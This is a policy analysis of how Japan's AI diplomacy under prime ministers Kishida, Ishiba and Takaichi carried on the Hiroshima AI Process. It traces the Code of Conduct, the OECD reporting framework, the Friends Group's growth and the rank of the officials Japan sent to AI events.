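# Japan's AI diplomacy from Kishida to Ishiba: what continued and what changed

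## What the Kishida government left in place in October 2024

The Hiroshima AI Process is a framework on advanced artificial intelligence that the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, created in 2023 during Japan's presidency. Its two core texts are the International Guiding Principles, which in their final form are for everyone involved with AI, and the International Code of Conduct, which is for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Both are voluntary. In May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, added the Friends Group, a looser association of countries and regions that support the spirit of the process.

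Kishida took office on 4 October 2021 and resigned on 1 October 2024, after 1,094 days, according to *KISHIDA Fumio*, a profile by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. Shigeru Ishiba succeeded him the same day and served until 21 October 2025, a total of 386 days according to the office's profile *ISHIBA Shigeru*. He formed his second cabinet on 11 November 2024. Takeshi Iwaya was Ishiba's only foreign minister. The profile *IWAYA Takeshi* lists him in both cabinets, and the office records a mid-term change at the agriculture ministry but none at the Foreign Ministry. Sanae Takaichi's cabinet, with Toshimitsu Motegi as foreign minister, took over on 21 October 2025, according to the office's *List of Ministers*. Takaichi was still prime minister in November 2026, when the news site Nippon.com published *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

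How far Japan's AI diplomacy continued under Ishiba depends first on what Kishida handed over, which was a mix of finished and half-finished work.

### From a summit paragraph to a code

The Hiroshima AI Process began as a response to ChatGPT. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025), written by two officials of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, starts its history with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. G7 digital ministers discussed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, at Takasaki in late April 2023, and G7 leaders met in Hiroshima three weeks later.

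In their communiqué, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group and hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. Ministers were to have help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that runs practical AI projects. The leaders suggested topics including copyright, transparency and disinformation, but did not ask for a code of conduct.

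That idea came from the ministers, who met online for an hour on 7 September 2023 with Japan's communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, in the chair. They agreed that a code for developers was urgent and outlined principles to base it on, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023). On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the finished Code of Conduct and a first version of the Guiding Principles, which covered developers only. On 1 December ministers extended the Guiding Principles to all "AI actors", including users, and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and the responsible use of AI. They packaged both texts with an OECD study of generative AI and a plan for joint projects against problems such as disinformation. The leaders endorsed the package that month, seven months after the Hiroshima summit.

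### What developers should do under the Code

The eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* come to this:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before release and after it.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse once a system is in use.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses.
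4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Protect the system, including its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), against intruders and insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
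8. Give priority to research on safety, security and social risks.
9. Give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Contribute to international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action is the most detailed. Developers should test a system at several points in its life, using both their own staff and independent outsiders, and should document the data and decisions used to develop it. The G7's list of dangers to test for is fairly concrete for a diplomatic text of 2023. It includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

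The Code is much less concrete about how to tell whether a developer has complied. It sets no threshold for when a system counts as "advanced", no pass mark for the tests and no penalty. Many of the actions are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and each government may carry out the actions in its own way. The G7 also presented the Code as a stopgap while governments "develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

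### The promise to check

The Code included a promise to develop ways of monitoring how organisations carry it out. G7 ministers took this up at their meeting in Italy on 14 and 15 March 2024, after Japan's presidency had ended. In an annex to their declaration, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, they undertook to "identify, develop, and introduce" monitoring tools. This led to the Reporting Framework, the public OECD questionnaire in which organisations describe what they do.

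The monitoring the ministers had in mind covers only organisations that volunteer for it. Its stated purpose is to encourage accountability and to learn whether the Code has any effect. A company can therefore ignore the Code, or follow it and report nothing, without breaking any rule of the process. The Code does tell organisations to obey existing laws, but those duties come from the laws.

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire from 19 July to 6 September 2024, according to a later statement by the G7 ministers. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. When Kishida resigned on 1 October and Ishiba succeeded him, the trial was over, but the G7 had not yet agreed on a final version.

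### Paris, 2 May 2024

In the same March declaration, the G7 ministers described the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in May, which Japan would chair, as a chance to promote the process. Kishida used the meeting to take the process beyond the G7. On 2 May he opened a side event on generative AI in Paris and announced the Friends Group in person, with 49 countries and regions as its first participants. The event lasted about 20 minutes, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD)* (2024).

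Kishida (2024) presented the process as his own work, saying "I launched the Hiroshima AI Process" in *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*. He described the Friends Group as a voluntary framework whose members would work to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code, and cooperate so that people everywhere could benefit from safe AI. He also promised a GPAI centre in Tokyo, which opened that July, and support for technology that verifies who produced a piece of content. In a second speech the same day, he pledged that Japan would take the lead on global rules for generative AI, as Nordot (2024) reported.

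Joining the group required very little of a government. Members are expected to support the spirit of the two texts and exchange information, but they have no treaty to ratify. This helps explain how Japan could launch the group with 49 members.

The list was also weighted towards Europe and the OECD. The European Union and its 27 member states filled 28 of the 49 places, and all but two of the OECD's members were included. The members from the developing world included India, Laos, Thailand and several Latin American countries, but no African country. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who joined the event online, said he hoped to see more participation from the Global South. The group had yet to meet in person when Ishiba took over.

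### How people judged it at the time

The warmest praise in Paris came from people with a stake in the project. Altman runs a company that the Code is meant for, and Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, who also praised Japan's efforts, leads the organisation that was to build the reporting tool. Opinion elsewhere was more divided. In October 2023 Reuters had called the coming Code a "landmark" in how major countries govern AI, in a story carried by the South China Morning Post.

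David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, was less enthusiastic. He saw the process as a rather incremental attempt at global regulation, according to GZERO's *Japan confronts the “dark side” of AI*. Boling said Japan wanted to influence how countries regulate AI, but its approach would be to "nudge countries, not judge countries". He thought the process would struggle to produce anything beyond high-level principles "with limited value".

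Boling's first point, that Japan would nudge, accurately describes a voluntary scheme, and Kishida would hardly have disputed it. The second, that nudging would achieve little, was a forecast that nobody could check in May 2024 because the reporting tool did not exist yet.

There was some evidence, though, that the voluntary Code had already influenced binding law. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, of the Washington think tank CSIS, agreed that the Code was too vague for developers to implement as it stood. But in *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, they reported that members of the European Parliament had told them the Code directly inspired some sections of the EU's AI Act. This is weaker evidence than a documented borrowing would be, because it rests on private conversations and the Japanese government paid for the paper. Four months into Ishiba's term, Habuka and Socol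 de la Osa (2025) also took a favourable view in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, treating the Code as pivotal to global AI governance.

### Who does the work

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications does most of the work on the process associated with Kishida. Its minister chaired the G7 meeting of September 2023 and the AI session of the OECD meeting in Paris, according to the ministry's *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024). One of its officials, Yoichi Iida, chairs both the Friends Group and the OECD's committee on digital policy. The ministry also hosts the group's meetings. The G7 has no permanent staff, and CSIS noted in 2024 that Japanese officials continued to staff and support the process after Italy took over the presidency.

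The Foreign Ministry works on a wider range of AI diplomacy but has a smaller role in the Hiroshima AI Process itself. Its page *AI Diplomacy* groups the process with the international AI summits, talks at the United Nations and the OECD, and agreements with individual countries and regions. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025) shows that Iida presided over the Friends Group's first in-person meeting, in February 2025, and that the Foreign Ministry sent a parliamentary vice-minister, who holds a junior political post below minister and state minister. The Foreign Ministry's role has grown since Ishiba left. In December 2025 it decided to assign officials in charge of AI to Japan's embassies, according to Asia News Network's *‘AI officials’ to be assigned to Japan’s embassies* (2025).

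The prime minister's office arranges for the prime minister to attend summits and launches and give speeches. This is a small part of the work, but no ministry can do it instead. Other departments have smaller roles. For instance, the Digital Agency and the economy ministry shared the chair at Takasaki with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, according to that ministry's *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023).

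Civil servants stay when a prime minister leaves, so meetings and questionnaires could continue after October 2024 even if neither Ishiba nor his ministers took an interest. A full calendar under Ishiba is therefore weak evidence of his own commitment. Iwaya's absence from a Friends Group meeting would not by itself amount to neglect either, because another ministry ran the group.

### Three tests of continuity

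Above all, Kishida left Japan with the role of convenor, meaning a state that brings others together, sets the agenda and keeps a forum running. In 2023 Japan had this role because it was its turn to lead the G7. But Japan had started the Friends Group itself, so it could go on convening it without holding the G7 presidency.

Three questions, which can have different answers, help to establish whether Japan kept that role:

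- **Institutions.** Did the Friends Group and the Reporting Framework keep working? The signs to look for are meetings, members, published reports and a Japanese chair.
- **Political commitment.** Did leaders spend time and rank on them? A prime minister who turns up counts for more than one who sends a video, and a minister for more than a parliamentary vice-minister.
- **Aims.** Did Japan still want the same things? In Kishida's Paris speech these were wide use of the Guiding Principles and the Code, cooperation that reached people all over the world, and technical remedies for risks such as disinformation.

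Kishida set a high bar for AI diplomacy, partly because of lucky timing. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, with the summit in his home constituency, and in 2024 it chaired the OECD's ministerial meeting for the first time in ten years. A fair comparison has to allow for Ishiba's lack of a similar platform, as Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025.

*Statement by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio upon the General Resignation* (Kishida, 2024), issued on 1 October 2024, reviewed his record on wages, nuclear power, the birth rate and defence, but did not mention AI. The G7's work on AI continued anyway. On 15 October its digital ministers met at Cernobbio in Italy, discussed the results of the OECD's trial and agreed to continue with the Reporting Framework. Those two weeks showed institutional continuity but not political commitment. However, one farewell speech is weak evidence about Kishida's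 own commitment, and he had launched the Friends Group in person five months before.

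## Institutional continuity: the Reporting Framework and the Friends Group

At Cernobbio in October 2024, two weeks into Ishiba's term, G7 ministers agreed to advance the Reporting Framework by the end of the year. The remaining work was mostly drafting and design. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists four tasks: comparing the draft with existing reporting schemes, streamlining the text, designing an online form, and proposing a brand for participating organisations.

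The G7 finished the Reporting Framework in the last days of Italy's presidency, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced the final version on 26 December 2024. The OECD opened the questionnaire on 7 February 2025 with an event at its Paris headquarters, timed for the AI summit that France held the following week. Thirteen companies had already promised to report, according to the OECD (2025). Six were American, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and seven were Japanese.

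The first deadline was 15 April, and the OECD published 19 reports on 22 April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists every company that had promised to report except Amazon, which reported in October. Seven reports came from Japan and six from the United States. Others came from small firms in Germany and Romania and a preparatory school in South Korea.

### What goes into a report

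An organisation may report if it is based in a member country of the OECD or of GPAI, or in another country that adheres to the OECD's AI principles. In the first version, it answered 39 questions in seven areas, which Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, set out as follows:

1. How the organisation identifies and evaluates risks.
2. How it manages those risks and keeps information secure.
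3. What it publishes about the abilities and limits of its advanced systems.
4. How it governs itself, handles incidents and informs the public.
5. How it helps people recognise AI-generated content, for example through labels or watermarks.
6. What research and investment it puts into AI safety and social risks.
7. How it helps people, and the world at large, to benefit from AI.

Some questions required a yes or no or a choice from a list, and others required free text. Organisations must give accurate information, answer every question and report once a year, according to a December 2025 briefing by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD, however, only invites them to update their reports annually. It posts all answers in full under the organisation's name.

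### What the reports cannot show

No one audits the companies' answers. The OECD states, where it posts them, that it does not review or verify reports and that taking part does not certify compliance with the Code of Conduct. The scheme also has no penalty for a company that exaggerates, leaves things out or stops reporting.

The first 24 reports were also very uneven. In a study published jointly by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which can change after publication. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

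More seriously, most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire, since questions like "Does your organization do X?" invite short, general answers. *Unmitigated?* (2026) adds that a company could describe its process for managing risks without naming any risk it faces.

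Bogen and colleagues still think the reporting is worthwhile. Writing a report may help a company find gaps in its policies or discover that nobody is responsible for something, and its business customers can read the result. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all reported, are donors to Brookings.) These benefits are real but fall short of the G7's aims in March 2024, which included learning whether the Code has any effect. A company's account of its own practices cannot show this without some record of what it did before the Code. CAIDP, which belongs to the Partners' Community, welcomed the first reports in June 2025 as a meaningful step but urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

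### From 19 reports to 60

After the first batch, only TELUS Digital, in May, and the Danish company Milestone, in mid-October, submitted reports before Ishiba left office on 21 October 2025. Amazon, Hitachi and the Japanese AI company ABEJA then reported within three weeks of each other, which brought the total to 24 in November, nine of them Japanese. India's Infosys submitted the 25th report at the end of December.

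Companies choose when to report, and those that met the April deadline had no reason to report again for a year, so it would be a stretch to blame Ishiba for the lull or credit Takaichi with the recovery. The weak interest among organisations that knew the scheme well is more significant. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had advised on its design submitted a report in the first round.

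The OECD responded by revising the questionnaire. At a meeting in Paris in November 2025, its staff proposed a simpler process, with more multiple-choice answers and different treatment for developers and users of AI. Japan's delegate, Teramura, asked them to consider smaller companies and readers of the reports. G7 ministers, meeting in Montréal that December, asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand.

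Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. It distinguishes between companies that build models, those that build applications and those that deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). It also covers newer technology such as AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to use it. *Unmitigated?* describes the new version as an improvement on the first round.

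By late November 2026, the OECD's list held 60 reports from 44 organisations. Of the 25 that reported in the first round, 16 had reported again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The other nine included Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, all of which had promised to use version 2.0. The yearly cycle is loose, since more than a third of the original participants have not kept up with it, although some were only weeks late.

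Ten of the 19 newcomers in 2026 were French, and only two were Japanese. France held the G7 presidency that year and the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris, so France may well have recruited some of the newcomers. Japanese companies dominated the first round, but the framework no longer depends on them.

### Tokyo, February 2025

The Friends Group met in person for the first time on 27 and 28 February 2025 at the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo. About 40 of its 55 members sent officials, typically at director-general level, the rank of a bureau head in a Japanese ministry. According to its March 2025 briefing, the communications ministry had three aims for the meeting: to involve more countries outside the G7, to train officials from developing countries in AI policy, and to get more companies to use the Reporting Framework.

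On the first day, delegates watched a video message from Ishiba, then heard from Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, and from the OECD, the World Bank and Japan's aid agency, JICA. They also visited the electronics company NEC and NICT, a national research institute for communications technology. On the second day, governments presented their own AI policies and discussed risks and global governance, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

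The main result of the Friends Group meeting was the Partners' Community, which gave companies, international organisations and non-profit bodies a formal role alongside governments. Partners are supposed to help member governments understand and apply the process, and to encourage AI developers to report. They pay nothing and take on no obligations. Thirteen of them spoke at the meeting, according to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025). The meeting produced no new rules or programme of work for members.

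Of the 16 founding partners, 12 were companies that had already promised to report to the OECD. The other four were the OECD itself, the World Bank, JICA and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk. So at first the community consisted mainly of organisations whose support Japan and the OECD already had. It became more varied as it grew. By 29 October 2025 it had ten more members, including Anthropic, Adobe, the World Economic Forum, the United Nations Development Programme and Impact AI, a South African company. It had 30 members in November and 38 by March 2026.

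### Counting the friends

Some official figures for the Friends Group count only countries, while others count "countries and regions", which adds the European Union as a member alongside its member states. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives 57 countries and one region on 29 October 2025, or 58 members. The ministry's November figure of 59 also includes the EU, so only one country, Switzerland, joined in between.

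For October 2024, the number has to come from the ministry's dated notices of new members. Five countries joined between the launch and Kishida's resignation, which makes 54. Viet Nam joined on 2 December 2024, and the resulting total of 55 matches the figure that the Foreign Ministry gave in February 2025. Counting the EU throughout, the growth looks like this:

| Period | Members at start | Members at end | Who joined |
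|---|---|---|---|
| Kishida, from the launch on 2 May 2024 | 49 | 54 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia |
| Ishiba, October 2024 to October 2025 | 54 | 58 | Viet Nam, Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt |
| Takaichi, to March 2026 | 58 | 66 | Switzerland and seven others |

Eight days after Ishiba left office, the ministry announced that Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt had joined the Friends Group, without saying when each had done so. They most likely joined during his term, as the announcement covered the eight months since the Tokyo meeting.

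On these figures, the group grew most slowly under Ishiba, when four members joined in almost 13 months, compared with five in Kishida's last five months and eight in Takaichi's first five. But the totals are a crude measure, because most of the countries that found it easiest to join had done so at the start. All four countries that joined under Ishiba are in Southeast Asia or Africa, where the original group had few members, and they include Indonesia, one of the world's most populous countries.

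The new members also exposed a mismatch between Friends Group membership and eligibility for the Reporting Framework. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations were ineligible or could not be sure they were eligible. These included Viet Nam, Malaysia and Indonesia, and four of the five countries that joined late in Kishida's term. Japan was therefore inviting governments to support a process whose main practical tool their companies might not be able to use. Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the framework to organisations from every Friends Group country.

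### Tokyo, March 2026

The second in-person meeting took place at the same hotel on 15 and 16 March 2026, under Takaichi. This time the OECD and the World Bank co-hosted, and 190 people attended. Nine countries took part at ministerial level, including Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Norway and Japan, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan's communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, spoke at the opening, and a state minister read Takaichi's message.

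Thirty-two partner organisations attended, twice as many as the Partners' Community had at its launch. But only about half of the members took part (34 of 66), down from nearly three-quarters a year earlier. The higher rank of the visitors is good evidence that some governments had come to take the group more seriously, but not that members in general had.

The 2026 meeting also produced the Action Plan 2026 (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026), which sets out voluntary projects for the following year under two headings, AI governance and the "social deployment" of AI, meaning its use in the economy and public life. Under AI governance, the OECD, Japan's communications ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry lead workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the Reporting Framework, while Singapore and Japan are comparing the Code of Conduct with the guidelines of the Association of Southeast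 Asian Nations (ASEAN). Under social deployment, the World Bank and the communications ministry run courses in Japan for officials from member countries, and other bodies train young people in AI.

The plan sets no specific commitments for most members. Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand are the only governments it names as project leaders. It does not ask members to change their laws or to get a set number of companies to report. Most of the individual pledges come from companies and other partners, and they vary widely. Adobe proposed a seminar on technology that records where an image came from, and SaferAI proposed a workshop on modelling large-scale risks. Several others, such as Autodesk and KDDI, mainly described existing work. Still, observers can check in March 2027 whether the workshops, courses and studies took place, which was not possible after the first meeting.

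### How much was new under Ishiba

On the Reporting Framework, Ishiba's government mostly completed work that was already under way. The OECD gave the G7 the results of its trial on 18 September 2024, while Kishida was still prime minister. Italy then chaired the negotiations that produced the final text, and the OECD has run the scheme since. Japan's distinctive contribution in 2025 was that a large share of the first companies to report were Japanese.

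The objection is weaker for the Friends Group. Kishida had launched it as a framework for governments, and it had never met in person. In Ishiba's first five months, Japan held the group's first in-person meeting and created the Partners' Community, which has since more than doubled in size and supplies much of the Action Plan. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs IKUINA Akiko attended the closing ceremony* (2025) described the process as moving from forming global AI governance to implementing it. That description was generous, since the meeting had no work plan, but the Partners' Community gave Japan a way to involve the companies that would have to do the implementing.

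The rest of Ishiba's term was quieter. The communications ministry said Japan's priorities for the process in 2025 were to increase use of the Reporting Framework and to add members to the Friends Group. Two organisations submitted their first reports between the end of April and Ishiba's departure, and three countries joined the group between the February meeting and his departure. The G7 leaders' statement of June 2025 mentioned the process and the group but gave neither a new task as large as the Code or the Reporting Framework.

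Preparations for the next meeting probably also began in this period. The communications ministry announced the meeting's dates on 29 October 2025, eight days after Takaichi took office, and officials are unlikely to have started from nothing in that time. Work done under Ishiba contributed to the ministers' meeting in Tokyo in March 2026 and the plan that came out of it, although the public record does not show how much.

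## Political commitment: what Ishiba and Foreign Minister Iwaya said and did

The subjects Ishiba chose to speak about and the people his government sent to AI events are better evidence of his own interest in AI diplomacy than the calendar of meetings. He backed the Hiroshima AI Process when AI was on the agenda but left it out of his biggest foreign policy speeches. Any mention of it by Iwaya is hard to find.

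### Ishiba's speeches

Seven weeks into his term, Ishiba attended the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro on 18 and 19 November 2024. According to the Government of Japan, he stressed Japan's initiative under the Hiroshima AI Process in a session on reforming global institutions, and said Japan would keep helping developing countries train people and build institutions. The audience was useful because six of the G20's member countries, including Brazil, China and South Africa, were outside the Friends Group at the time. But AI was already on the agenda for that session, and the process was a small part of what Ishiba said in Rio. He also spoke about hunger, farming, plastic pollution, natural disasters and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

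Ishiba set out his plans for the year in a speech to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 24 January 2025 (Ishiba, 2025, *Policy Speech by Prime Minister ISHIBA Shigeru to the 217th Session*). He described AI as vital to Japan's competitiveness and promised a law that would balance innovation against risk. He also promised legislation to attract more than 50 trillion yen of investment in AI and semiconductors, and hoped AI would help to keep local services going as the population shrinks. The foreign policy part of the speech covered the United States, South Korea, Southeast Asia, Ukraine, China, Russia, North Korea, climate change and gas supplies. It did not mention AI, although the Friends Group was due to meet in Tokyo less than five weeks later.

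Ishiba's fullest statement on the process was the video message that opened that meeting on 27 February. In about 400 words, Ishiba (2025), in *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA for the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, made these points:

- AI can help to solve social problems, but it also brings risks such as manipulated information and leaks of sensitive data.
- Japan led the launch of the process in 2023.
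- The Reporting Framework should make developers more transparent and accountable while also promoting innovation.
- Japan would strengthen the Friends Group by working with international organisations and companies to improve conditions for developing and using AI, including in developing countries.
- As part of this, Japan would create a new AI law and try to become the world's "friendliest country" for AI research, development and deployment.
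- Countries need to cooperate because AI is changing so fast.

In the message, Ishiba endorsed everything Kishida had left behind. His pledge to work with companies also fitted the new Partners' Community. But the only promise with a date was the domestic law, which he planned to submit during the current Diet session. He set no target for new members or company reports and did not mention a second meeting.

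His next big opportunity was the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, in June. At his closing press conference on 17 June, Ishiba (2025), in *Press Conference by Prime Minister ISHIBA Shigeru Regarding His Attendance*, named emerging technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology" as the third of four main topics. He spent less time on this topic than on wildfires, and discussed only quantum technology, on which the G7 had just agreed a common vision for the first time. The emphasis is understandable because the quantum vision was newer. But the G7 leaders' statement on AI had mentioned both the process and the Friends Group, and Ishiba mentioned neither.

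The day before, Ishiba had spoken about critical minerals at a 40-minute working lunch on economic growth and security, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *G7 Kananaskis Summit Session 2 (Working Lunch)* (2025). He may have said more about AI in another session, but he did not mention it in his own account of his meetings with individual leaders in Kananaskis. He discussed the alliance and tariffs with Donald Trump, defence agreements and gas with Canada's Mark Carney, and mainly North Korea with South Korea's Lee Jae-myung.

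Ishiba addressed the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, two days before the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. His speech, *Address by Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru at the Eightieth Session* (Ishiba, 2025), concentrated on Security Council reform, Gaza and nuclear weapons, and did not mention AI. He cited the Pact for the Future, which UN members had adopted the year before, but only for its call to reform the Security Council. The Global Dialogue came out of the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the same pact.

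Ishiba did not raise AI the next morning either, when he summed up the trip for reporters (Ishiba 2025, *Press Conference by Prime Minister ISHIBA Shigeru Following his Visit*). He covered his talks with Trump and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and argued for exporting more rice.

### Iwaya's few words

Iwaya's record looks much the same, with even less about AI. The Japanese foreign ministry's list *Speeches by the Foreign Minister IWAYA Takeshi* (2025) has 29 entries, from October 2024 to September 2025. None has AI in its title, while six concern nuclear weapons. The list includes a video message to the ASEAN Future Forum, dated the day before the Friends Group met in Tokyo, but no message to the Friends Group.

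AI would have fitted most naturally into Iwaya's speech *Japan's Foreign Policy and Global Governance*, which he gave in New York on 22 September 2025. He mentioned AI twice, once with biotechnology as a source of new challenges and once with digital healthcare as an area where Japan could help Africa. On global governance, he discussed UN reform, development finance, human security and disasters. He ended by saying that Japan would become a "hub" connecting countries, which is close to the role of convenor. The Friends Group would have been an obvious example, but he did not mention it or the Hiroshima AI Process.

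*Resolving Issues of Concern through “Dialogue and Harmony”* (Iwaya and Hosoya, 2025), a long interview about Japanese diplomacy in 2025, covered Ukraine, Gaza, the United States, China, Korea and Southeast Asia, but not AI. Iwaya did not bring it up, and Yuichi Hosoya, a professor of international politics at Keio University, did not ask him about it.

News reports give a similar picture of Iwaya's priorities. The Japan Times reported that he made the alliance with the United States his top priority in his January speech to the Diet. *Japan Digest February 2025* (2025), from the Indian think tank IDSA, reports that before the G20 foreign ministers' meeting in February, he listed Ukraine, Gaza, disaster management and debt relief among Japan's topics.

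Iwaya may still have raised AI in some of the more than 200 meetings that, by his own count, he held with other countries' ministers in a year. But much of what the Foreign Ministry said publicly about AI came from officials and junior politicians. In January 2025, for example, Ambassador Mikanagi's statement *AI独立国際科学パネル及びAIガバナンス・グローバル・ダイアログに関する非公式協議における御巫大使ステートメント* (2025) set out Japan's position in the UN talks on a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

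The clearest case came on 25 September, when the UN launched that dialogue in New York. Iwaya spoke that day at UN meetings on Palestinian refugees and peacebuilding, while Takeshi Akahori, a senior career diplomat, spoke at the AI launch. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs* (2025), Akahori told delegates about the Hiroshima AI Process and said Japan intended to take an active part in the dialogue. He also cited the process that day at a Security Council debate on AI convened by South Korea's president (*Statement by Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs*, 2025). On the 26th, Iwaya attended a ministerial meeting of a different friends group, on universal health coverage.

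### Who represented Japan

The table sets the main AI events of Ishiba's term beside Kishida's launch of the Friends Group and two events under Takaichi.

| Event | For Japan | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the Friends Group, Paris, May 2024 | Fumio Kishida | Prime minister, in person |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Hisashi Matsumoto | Parliamentary vice-minister |
| Friends Group opening, Tokyo, February 2025 | Shigeru Ishiba | Prime minister, by video |
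| Friends Group closing, Tokyo, February 2025 | Akiko Ikuina | Parliamentary vice-minister |
| Launch of the Global Dialogue, New York, September 2025 | Takeshi Akahori | Senior deputy minister (an official) |
| Friends Group opening, Tokyo, March 2026 | Sanae Takaichi | Prime minister, in a message read by a state minister |
| First full Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Yohei Onishi | Parliamentary vice-minister |

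The low rank of Japan's delegates stood out most in Paris in February 2025. Leaders or vice-presidents of 31 countries attended, according to the communications ministry's December 2025 briefing. Japan sent Matsumoto (not Takeaki Matsumoto, who chaired the G7 ministers in 2023) and a senior official from the communications ministry.

The government was better represented at the Tokyo meeting than the table suggests. Minoru Kiuchi, a Cabinet Office minister, took part, and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, sent a video. The communications ministry sent its state minister and a senior official.

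A speaker's rank is only a rough guide to how much a government cares. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026) shows that Onishi, a politician two rungs below a minister, announced in Geneva that Japan would host an AI summit at the earliest opportunity. That was bigger news than anything in Ishiba's video.

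### Kishida, Ishiba and Takaichi compared

Kishida was the most personally involved of the three prime ministers. He announced the Friends Group in person and presented the Hiroshima AI Process as his own work. Ishiba credited the country, saying that "Japan led the launch". Takaichi also credited Japan, but in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Takaichi, 2026) she recalled that as communications minister in 2016 she had proposed international talks on AI at a G7 meeting, which led to guidelines for AI research and development. Neither successor mentioned Kishida by name.

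Ishiba's and Takaichi's messages were about equally long, and both combined praise for the process with domestic plans. Ishiba promised a law, while Takaichi said she had made AI a cornerstone of her growth strategy. On form alone, Ishiba did slightly more because he appeared on screen. Takaichi did not attend her meeting, even though it drew higher-ranking guests than his.

The two foreign ministers were even closer. In his February 2026 speech to the Diet, *Foreign Policy Speech by Minister for Foreign Affairs Motegi*, Motegi mentioned AI in a single phrase, promising to work towards a "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI ecosystem. He put this under economic diplomacy, beside trade agreements, and did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process.

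The prime minister's personal involvement dropped after Kishida and remained lower after Ishiba, so Kishida's trip to Paris now looks like the exception.

### Why the profile fell

Neither Ishiba nor Iwaya explained in these speeches why he said so little about the process, so the reasons below are inferences from other events at the time. Some fit the dates better than others.

Japan chaired both the G7 and the OECD meetings under Kishida, but neither under Ishiba. In 2025 Canada set the G7's agenda, and Japanese officials could only ask it to keep promoting the process, which they did. This helps explain the silence at Kananaskis, but not the prime minister's absence in Tokyo, where Japan was the host and the hotel was a short drive away.

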